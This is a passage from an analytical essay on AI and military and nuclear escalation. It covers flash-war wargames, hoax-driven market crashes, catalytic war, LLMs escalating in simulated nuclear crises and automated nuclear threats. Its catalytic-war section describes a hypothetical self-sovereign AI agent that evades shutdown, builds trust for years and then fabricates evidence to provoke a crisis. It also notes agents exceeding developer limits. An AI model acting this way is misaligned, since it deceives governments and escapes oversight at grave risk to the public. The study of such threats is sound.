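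Armed forces might accept the risk because they fear being slower than an enemy who has already accepted it. American officers are generally reluctant to give up control, according to Scharre, and with good reason. A government can tell a captain to defend the ship but not to start a war, and trust the captain to work out what that means. It is much less clear that an AI system would understand such an order the same way.

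### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and everyone has autonomous weapons. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

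Using the settings as a signal would be difficult in practice. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) says a rival can't readily verify whether a vehicle is under remote control or acting by itself.

The fighting in the game killed people, although Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said that it was "a different game after that". Some evidence does suggest that losing a machine provokes less anger. In March 2023 an American Reaper drone crashed after a Russian military aircraft collided with it over the Black Sea, and the incident did not lead to fighting between the two countries. CNAS suggests that uncrewed vehicles could serve as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, letting governments risk machines rather than lives. Putting no lives at risk may also make these vehicles weaker deterrents, since the RAND game suggested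 that crewed forces may deter better. Uncrewed vehicles could therefore make each clash less dangerous but encourage governments to risk more clashes.

RAND calls its work exploratory. A single wargame can show that an outcome is conceivable but not how likely it is, and the machines in it can only behave as people imagine they would.

Most later games have addressed other questions. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to see how robotic combat vehicles would perform in small battles between American and Russian troops. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports on an exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, set six years in the future, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines while the United States and China both have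 large uncrewed forces in the South China Sea. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the participants included people from AI companies, governments and armed forces. They tested safety rules for uncrewed vehicles and did not measure how often automated fleets start fights.

War on the Rocks calls for wargames that are run like scientific experiments, under controlled conditions and with many repetitions. Such games would be especially useful for studying flash wars, because a small change in the rules could decide whether an exchange escalates or dies out.

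### From false news to falling markets

False reports have spread from the news to the markets. At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The account had nearly two million followers, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Users shared the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014).

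MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reported that the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 143 points, or 1%. The fall and the recovery each took a couple of minutes. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

Automated trading probably made the fall worse but may not have started it. In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) reports that Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex thinks people made the first trades and programs then joined in. High-frequency traders did not react to the message for 15 seconds, although most of their programs respond within milliseconds. A fifth of the market's trading volume vanished in 20 seconds. But *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that cause and effect are hard to establish because firms keep their programs secret.

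Prices recovered because the story was easy to disprove. Reporters work inside the White House, and the message never appeared on the Associated Press's news wire. The agency denied the story at 1:12 p.m., according to the Associated Press (2013), and the White House confirmed that nothing had happened. If the reported timings are right, prices began to recover before the agency's formal denial, presumably because some traders had already checked the story.

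*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) sets out three conditions for a repeat on this scale if AI agents were trading on the news. A false story would have to reach many agents at once, few others could be trading at the time, and the agents would have to act before anyone could override them. Trading is more likely to be thin now that American shares have new overnight sessions.

The other well-known case involved AI directly. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show black smoke near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Experts thought it was probably AI-generated. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated the claim of an explosion to more than three million followers, and an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed also repeated it (Marcelo, 2023, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*). The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within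 minutes. Government bonds and gold briefly rose as investors looked for safer investments.

Traders may have recognized the picture as fake before officials denied it. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports that the index was back in positive territory by 10:11 a.m. Kertscher, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, says the local fire department issued its denial just before 10:30. The building in the picture did not look much like the Pentagon. Snopes, another fact-checking site, says only that the picture may have caused the fall, and Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*, notes that investors were already nervous because the US government was close to defaulting on its debt.

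Neither report caused a military alert. Both were about buildings in or near Washington, and the people who would have ordered an alert could find out almost at once that the reports were false. A false report of a sinking in the South China Sea would be much harder to check, since few journalists are there and navies often keep their ships' positions secret.

The danger grows when one false report produces what looks like independent evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has attacked a ship, which is odds of 1 to 19. The officer then sees a news report that would be five times as likely if the attack were real, which raises the odds to 5 to 19, or about 21%. Next, share prices fall and angry posts surge. If the officer treats each as independent evidence as strong as the report, the odds reach 125 to 19, or about 87%. But if the report caused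 both the selling and the posts, they are not new evidence of an attack, and the estimate should stay at 21%. Software that collects data from many sources could make the same mistake within seconds.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes. The third party usually has something to gain, and it may want only a crisis rather than a war. Apartheid South Africa, for example, secretly built six nuclear bombs and planned to reveal them if it faced a serious threat, hoping the United States would step in.

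Computer networks have made provocation possible for much smaller groups. The Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility for the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House. If the report had come during a standoff between the United States and Russia, some officials might have suspected Russia first.

Panda (2026) argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that the third party could soon be an AI agent acting on its own. This "self-sovereign" AI could earn money and pay for its own computing. It would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data centre. It would not need access to nuclear weapons, or even a goal that involved war. A crisis might help it reach a more ordinary goal, such as getting more computing power.

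In one of Panda's examples, an AI agent relies on data centres that two nuclear powers are competing to regulate, so it would benefit from a crisis between them. In another, an agent poses online as an independent weapons analyst for years and is never wrong. Then, during a confrontation between two countries, it publishes invented evidence that one of them has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The other country's analysts trust the agent because of its record, and their government raises the alert level. Panda admits that this second example assumes the analysts do not have equally good AI to help them check the evidence.

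Even if investigators discovered the agent, a frightened government might believe that its rival controlled it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) see a related gap in defence planning. Governments prepare for threats from states and groups of people, but an AI system outside human control would have different motives and might be impossible to deter.

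Panda thinks self-sovereign AI is getting closer but does not claim that it already exists. Panda made the argument after a summer in which AI agents exceeded limits set by their developers. An agent that exceeds a limit during a test is still far from being able to pay its own bills and deceive two governments. An agent whose goal required it to keep running would also have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy power stations and data centres. The greater danger is that it would start a small crisis and misjudge how far the crisis would escalate.

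For now, the third party is more likely to be a group of people using AI. Either way, governments would need to find out quickly who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on crisis exercises about a "robot insurgency". The participants' priorities included rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

### A hypothetical collision, minute by minute

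In the following invented example, an American uncrewed boat is patrolling near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. It is 2 p.m. on a winter weekday in Beijing and 1 a.m. in Washington and New York.

| Minute | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The boat hits a Chinese frigate and injures three sailors. | The frigate's captain, by reporting a probable accident and holding fire |
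| 1 | A second American boat turns towards the scene, and Chinese drones in automatic mode sink it. | Nobody, unless an officer has already set the drones to wait for approval |
| 4 | Video of the smoke appears online. Fake accounts say that it shows a missile strike on an American destroyer. | Either navy, by announcing that there was a collision |
| 6 | Trading programs react to the posts, and American share prices fall 4%. | Exchange officials, by halting trading, or firms, by switching off their programs |
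| 10 | News sites report the fall as a sign of war. Software at an American headquarters combines the posts, the fall and the lost boats, and recommends moving bombers out of reach of Chinese missiles. | An analyst, by noticing that the posts caused the fall |
| 15 | The American commander agrees, and bombers take off from Guam. | The commander, by first waiting for the destroyer to answer its radio |
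| 22 | Chinese software flags the take-offs as preparation for an attack, and a Chinese commander puts missile units on alert. | The Chinese commander, or an American officer who calls to explain the flights |
| 30 | Aides wake the president. Both leaders hear about the other side's alert before they hear about the collision. | Either leader, by calling the other and keeping forces where they are |

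Only the sinking at minute 1 happens too fast for people to prevent. At every later step, somebody could stop the crisis by sending a short message or waiting a few minutes.

But waiting would be dangerous if the attack were real. According to CNAS, a navy that fires the first surprise salvo of missiles can gain a decisive advantage within minutes, and China's missiles would do much more damage to aircraft still on the ground. As with the bombers of the 1950s, a take-off meant to protect the aircraft could look like the start of a raid. Each government would probably also believe that it had a right to be near the reef and that the other had caused the collision.

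People have handled a worse collision without a war. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 spy plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. China held its crew for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology. In the hypothetical, nobody has died, but commanders have moved bombers and missile units within half an hour.

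That timing is the least certain part of the example. A real headquarters might wait an hour for more information, and by then the destroyer's crew would have reported that they were safe. The example also depends on several people in a row making the wrong choice.

### Leaders still control the major steps

No flash war has ever happened, and political leaders still made the big decisions in recent conflicts. CNAS notes that few major wars have begun with an accident. AI Frontiers points out that American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

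CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* supports this view with an experiment. It criticises warnings about flash wars for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and describes a more controlled test from early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis over a small ally. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, one that had an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and one that did not know what they were.

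In the first round, each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response, and no one relied on military action alone. The players who did not know about the rival's AI worried about this, but they responded with more diplomacy.

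CSIS also argues that a program trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. The argument is fair for software that forecasts what a rival will do, but less reassuring for a missile defence system, which reacts to an object on radar regardless of how often wars happen.

With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. CSIS also scripted the rival's moves, and the players had time to discuss each round, so automated forces could not react to one another. The result suggests that experienced officials do not panic merely because a rival has AI, but the experiment did not test whether machines might start a fight before those officials meet.

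The lack of a flash war so far is also weak evidence, because large automated fleets from rival powers have not yet spent years operating side by side. But the objection is right about the present, and anyone explaining how AI could turn an incident into a major war today has to say why leaders would go along with it.

Interacting AI systems could widen a crisis by acting on a false report. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. CNAS describes this as perhaps the best example of a partly inadvertent escalation. The attack appears to have been entirely imaginary, the result of tension, bad weather and false radar returns. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same day, and within three days Congress had given him the authority to widen the war. People made all these decisions.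 The American commander at the scene had sent a message doubting many of the reported torpedoes, and it reached Washington before the strikes began.

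## Does AI make nuclear use more likely?

AI could make a nuclear decision worse by giving leaders aggressive advice or by misleading them about whether an attack has begun. A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to question the warning, whereas President Johnson had hours to question the reports from the Gulf of Tonkin, and North Vietnam could not have struck Washington. AI could also help one country find and destroy another's nuclear forces before they can retaliate, which would give both sides a reason to strike first.

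### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence about AI advice comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had LLMs play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%).

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in total. One country had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads, a larger army and a leader described in the instructions as unpredictable. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

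Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear launch, described in words without numbers to show which was more extreme. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more violent one, and told only the side that had made the move that it was an accident.

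Payne counted a game as involving nuclear use if a side fired at least one tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. Alerts and threats did not count.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further | Launched an all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
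| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack. GPT-5.2 launched two others by accident, after choosing a limited nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other. In the only game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

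GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that training had taught the model restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Even so, someone who tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

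The 95% figure is not a forecast of what would happen if governments took advice from AI. The game's rules rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. Nuclear strikes reduced a player's forces, but every game still had a winner, whereas in a real nuclear war both sides might lose most of their people. Payne also did not have people play the same game. They might have used nuclear weapons often too, knowing that nobody would die.

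Research from 2024 had already suggested that LLMs were too aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several LLMs tended to escalate simple imaginary conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the LLMs' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

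The models in those two experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones have replaced Payne's three as well, so the exact rates of escalation describe only older models. But the tendency to escalate persisted across quite different experiments from 2024 to 2026, which is a good reason to test for it in any model that a military headquarters plans to use.

### Would a leader follow such advice?

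The obvious objection is that no president would let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes this. Leaders have also rejected aggressive advice from people. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes and an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

But a leader can reject an LLM's advice only if they can recognise it. Shanahan worries about LLMs that officials use outside the nuclear command system, for example to analyse a problem or draft an intelligence assessment. The LLMs' output may reach nuclear planners unlabelled, inside a longer document. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

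An LLM could also affect a decision by leaving out an option. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written lists of options that omit more creative solutions. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne's models never made any concession, so a similar model might not have listed removing the missiles as an option.

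This should be easy to fix in calm conditions. An officer who asks an LLM for possible concessions will get plenty, and a human adviser can add others. But during a crisis, an exhausted staff may take the first list and not ask for a second. No public evidence shows that an LLM has influenced a decision about using nuclear weapons, though the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 shows how far something a chatbot made up can spread within a military headquarters.

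### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

When Stanislav Petrov's computers reported an American attack in September 1983, he had two good reasons to doubt them. The satellites had reported only five missiles, and a country trying to disarm the Soviet Union would have fired hundreds. Ground radar had also detected nothing, as War on the Rocks explains. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

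It is hard to know how close the Petrov incident came to causing a war. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. But Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have noticed that radar had detected nothing.

War on the Rocks argued in 2024 that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used. This argument is less convincing now because a current LLM could easily explain why a surprise attack with five missiles makes no sense. The way software presents evidence is a more lasting problem. If a program combined satellite and radar data into a single estimate, such as an 80% chance of attack, an officer might never learn that the two sources conflicted.

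AI could still improve early warning. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In a calm period, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, and an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, with a daily chance of one in 100, the same alarm would have about a 99% chance of being real.

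Now suppose that AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, which is a clear improvement. Each alarm would then have a 9% chance of being real in the calm period and a 99.9% chance in the crisis. Officers would have less practice at recognising false alarms and more reason to believe each alarm.

A second kind of sensor helps more in the crisis. If radar would miss a real attack only one time in 1,000 and it detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from the original 99% to about 9%. This may not work if both sensors rely on the same AI model to interpret their signals.

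### How much time would a leader have?

A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time officers must detect the launch, check the data and brief the leader, who must then decide what to do and get an order to the forces. A missile from a nearby submarine could leave much less time.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Michael Horowitz, argues that AI programs that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think. This could matter a great deal, because people under time pressure tend to make quick judgements instead of reasoning carefully. Software also does not get tired or angry, as officers on a night shift may.

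Faster conventional warfare could reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing its headquarters on the first day of a war may decide to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles have landed. It may also authorise officers to launch if they lose contact with their leaders. Either policy makes retaliation more certain but increases the danger from a false alarm or a broken communications link.

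Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war has gone badly and that time is short, so faster fighting may change less than people expect. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share a command network, because an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association warns that AI-assisted targeting could lead to attacks on sites linked to nuclear weapons, and says that India carried out such an attack against Pakistan in 2025. One of the air bases India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

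### How much AI is in nuclear command today?

Specialists give conflicting accounts of whether nuclear powers are adding AI to nuclear command and control. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision-making, although he thought its use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". A year later, the Arms Control Association wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI to nuclear command and control. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the Pentagon, also says all three are moving fast.

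Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI plans, behind intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Their example of progress is using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

These accounts differ partly because the boundaries of nuclear command are unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed them information. An official could truthfully say that no AI system has a role in launch decisions even if AI selected much of what the president sees. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep people in charge.

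Most of the details are secret, so nobody outside government can settle the question. But claims of a rush to automate nuclear command seldom name a specific system, and Scharre and Depp's more cautious account fits the public evidence better.

### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut those weapons off from the enemy's leaders, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed each possibility with 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, though they stress how uncertain this is.

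Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. But modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine many faint clues, including sounds, the effect of a steel hull on the Earth's magnetic field and slight surface wakes that satellites might detect. Underwater drones could collect more data.

But covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones. They have limited endurance, can't easily communicate in secret and would be easy to sabotage near an enemy's coast. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Horowitz adds that even finding British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would require a sensor network with better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

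Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. Satellites collect more pictures than people can examine, and China displays its missile trucks at parades, which gives engineers images to train their software on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

An attacker must also hit the truck before it drives away. After half an hour, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position. That area covers up to 2,800 square kilometres, although roads and hills would rule out much of it. After ten minutes, the area is only about 310 square kilometres. AI would therefore be most dangerous if it could follow the trucks continuously, or if the attacker had weapons close enough to arrive within minutes. The defender can respond with decoys, tunnels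 and netting over roads, none of which requires advanced AI.

The attacker must succeed against every target at nearly the same time. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. Even at 99.9% for each target, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will survive, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

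In practice, the chances of finding each submarine would be linked. A breakthrough in detection might expose all of them, or one successful trick might hide them all. The attacker could not test the full plan to find out which would happen, and a president would have to risk the country's survival on software that had never been used for this task.

### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

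Attacking command networks is no easier. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI can't change that. Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible danger and the hardest to judge. An intrusion might delay retaliation while the attacker searches for the remaining missiles. But hackers can't rehearse such an attack on the real network without risking that the other side notices and thinks a war has begun.

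Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander in case a nuclear attack destroys the country.

Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can use decoys, which often cost far less than the interceptors needed to destroy them. AI could help distinguish decoys from warheads, but a rival that knows others are watching its missile tests can alter those tests to mislead the software.

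### What if one country had a large lead?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine the threat of retaliation, because a successful first strike might begin and end a war within hours.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion if the attacker improves faster than the defender can respond. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. This advantage lasted for years, though it was never great enough for a disarming attack.

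A future advantage might be harder for rivals to see. A country that filled the ocean with sensors would alert them, and they could start working on countermeasures. They might not notice if the country only improved the software that searches its existing satellite images.

An attack can be tempting even if it would only partly succeed. American nuclear planners have long tried to limit the damage an enemy could do, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. The more damage an early attack would prevent, the less sure a leader has to be that the enemy is about to strike before ordering one. Many academic experts reply that even a few nuclear explosions would be an unbearable loss, so most leaders would still wait.

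The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders had political and moral objections to starting another war, and similar objections would probably restrain a government with a lead in AI.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case is strongest on the physical obstacles to a disarming attack, such as the size of the ocean and the depth of bunkers, which AI does not change. It is weaker on cyber attacks, where software alone could determine whether an attack succeeds and outsiders know little about either side's defences.

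Even if deterrence holds, countries may take dangerous steps to preserve it. Winter-Levy mentions driving missile trucks faster, sending fewer radio messages and letting more junior officers order a launch. All of these make a force harder to destroy and an accident more likely.

### Why insecure countries may take more risks

Horowitz argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in risky ways. By the same logic, a country that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in a surprise attack may think that automating its nuclear forces is worth the risk of a software failure.

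The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, shows how such fears can lead to automation. When officers activated it, sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If the system detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed everyone who could order it. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

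The United States has been more cautious. It decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, and in 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said he liked having a "man in the loop". Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers as well as the Poseidon underwater drone. Horowitz thinks that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be especially tempted by automation because they consider their forces vulnerable. Authoritarian leaders may also favor automation because it reduces their reliance on officers who could join a coup.

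The argument is plausible but hard to test. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it had tens of thousands of warheads and many missile submarines, so even a large arsenal did not make its leaders confident enough to do without such a system. Historians can explain this by the leaders' fear of a sudden attack on Moscow, but measuring a government's confidence beforehand and predicting what it will automate is much harder.

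If Horowitz is right, better tracking of submarines could be dangerous even if nobody uses it to attack. A country that thinks its submarines are no longer safe has more reason to automate its warning and launch systems, which could make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Does experience make nuclear AI safer?

People usually trust a new tool too much at first and then too little, and Horowitz expects the same in nuclear warning. Officers may initially believe a new program's false alarms, then later ignore the program when it correctly identifies another system's alarm as false. They should eventually correct both mistakes as they gain experience.

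Distrust of new technology has done harm before. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted repeating and breech-loading rifles, which soldiers could reload faster, and kept older weapons even though the new ones worked. But Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in early warning, because it would help protect against overconfidence.

Learning from experience is unusually hard in nuclear warning. Operators can count a program's false alarms, but they can't learn how often it would miss a real attack, because no warning system has ever faced one. Officers who know a program's weaknesses well after two years of use may also have to start over when engineers replace it with a model that has different ones. Frequent updates could keep officers in the early period of use, when misplaced trust is most likely.

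### Does automation make nuclear threats more effective?

A government might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others rather than to protect itself. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attacks if NATO intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction, but a computer programmed to launch would not take that risk into account.

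The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. They may still crash if the other driver doesn't notice or has done the same thing.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain, each using a scenario set in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened a nuclear attack on Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the other, an AI system would launch the nuclear attack automatically if it detected a NATO strike on those forces. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

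| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about nine points |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. But 42% to 47% supported defying Putin in either case. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result.

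The result for members of Parliament is the most interesting, because politicians would make the decision. They thought a nuclear attack was equally likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge. They may also have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down.

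The August article says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to give way, but neither effect appeared in all three experiments. Participants also knew that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge whether Russia was bluffing, and Russia would find it hard to prove that it wasn't without revealing how its system worked.

Automation could also hurt the country that used it. Putin would be unable to change his mind, and a flock of birds or a software fault might start a war he did not want. In the first experiment, automation raised people's estimate of the risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. That perceived risk might help Putin frighten Britain, but Russians would face retaliation if an accidental launch happened.

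### Which of these dangers depend on constant use?

Of the ways AI could make nuclear use more likely, bad advice depends most on AI being in constant use. A government could end up consulting an LLM about nuclear weapons without ever deciding to, if its officials use one every day to summarise intelligence and draft options and continue when a crisis begins. If LLMs stayed in a laboratory until a war, leaders would have to choose to consult them, and most would probably refuse.

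Nuclear warning systems produced false alarms before AI, and they would run all day without it. Constant use of AI matters here mainly because of updates. An update can correct a fault overnight, but it can also introduce a new one that officers have not yet learned to recognise.

An automated nuclear threat does not need to be in constant use, and in that respect it is much more like a stockpiled weapon than a trading program. Perimeter was meant to stay switched off until a crisis, and a country could build a similar system with fixed rules and no machine learning.

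The threat to submarines and missile trucks depends only partly on constant AI use. Tracking them would require sensors and software that run all the time, and frequent updates could improve the tracking without a rival's knowledge. But a government that learned to find every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep this secret until a war. The danger would remain even if banks, media platforms and ordinary military staff stopped using AI.

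## Why does the AI race have no obvious stopping point?

A government that gave up AI while its rivals kept using it would probably fall behind. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, but both agreed to stop some activities. Activities that rivals could agree to stop are harder to find in the AI race.

### How the nuclear powers found places to stop

A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a test in the open air also scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect. Missile silos are large and slow to build, and by the 1960s satellites could photograph them. A country that stops testing bombs or digging silos also gives up fairly little. It loses future improvements but keeps the weapons it has already made and the protection they provide.

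Even so, the superpowers had to negotiate every pause. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it was suspending testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both had tests planned and went ahead. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and worked out how a network of monitoring stations could detect explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to begin. The superpowers hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November.

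After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years. But the moratorium rested only on matching promises, and the talks did not produce a treaty to replace them. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, so it must have been preparing for months. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

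The factories had kept working throughout. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to more than 22,000 in 1961.

Limits on missiles took even longer to agree. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the start of talks, which then ran from November 1969 to May 1972. The resulting SALT I agreements included the treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side used satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, which neither side could count by satellite, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads.

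### Why AI is harder to pause

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear test explosion. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expected new models to make misuse and misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) significantly more dangerous "every couple of weeks". When improvements come this often, there seems to be little point in stopping before any particular one, and nobody can be sure which one will cross a dangerous line.

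Private companies do most AI development. Eisenhower could halt American nuclear tests with an order, but an AI pause needs several competing companies to agree or a government to compel them. Such an agreement among American companies might break antitrust law.

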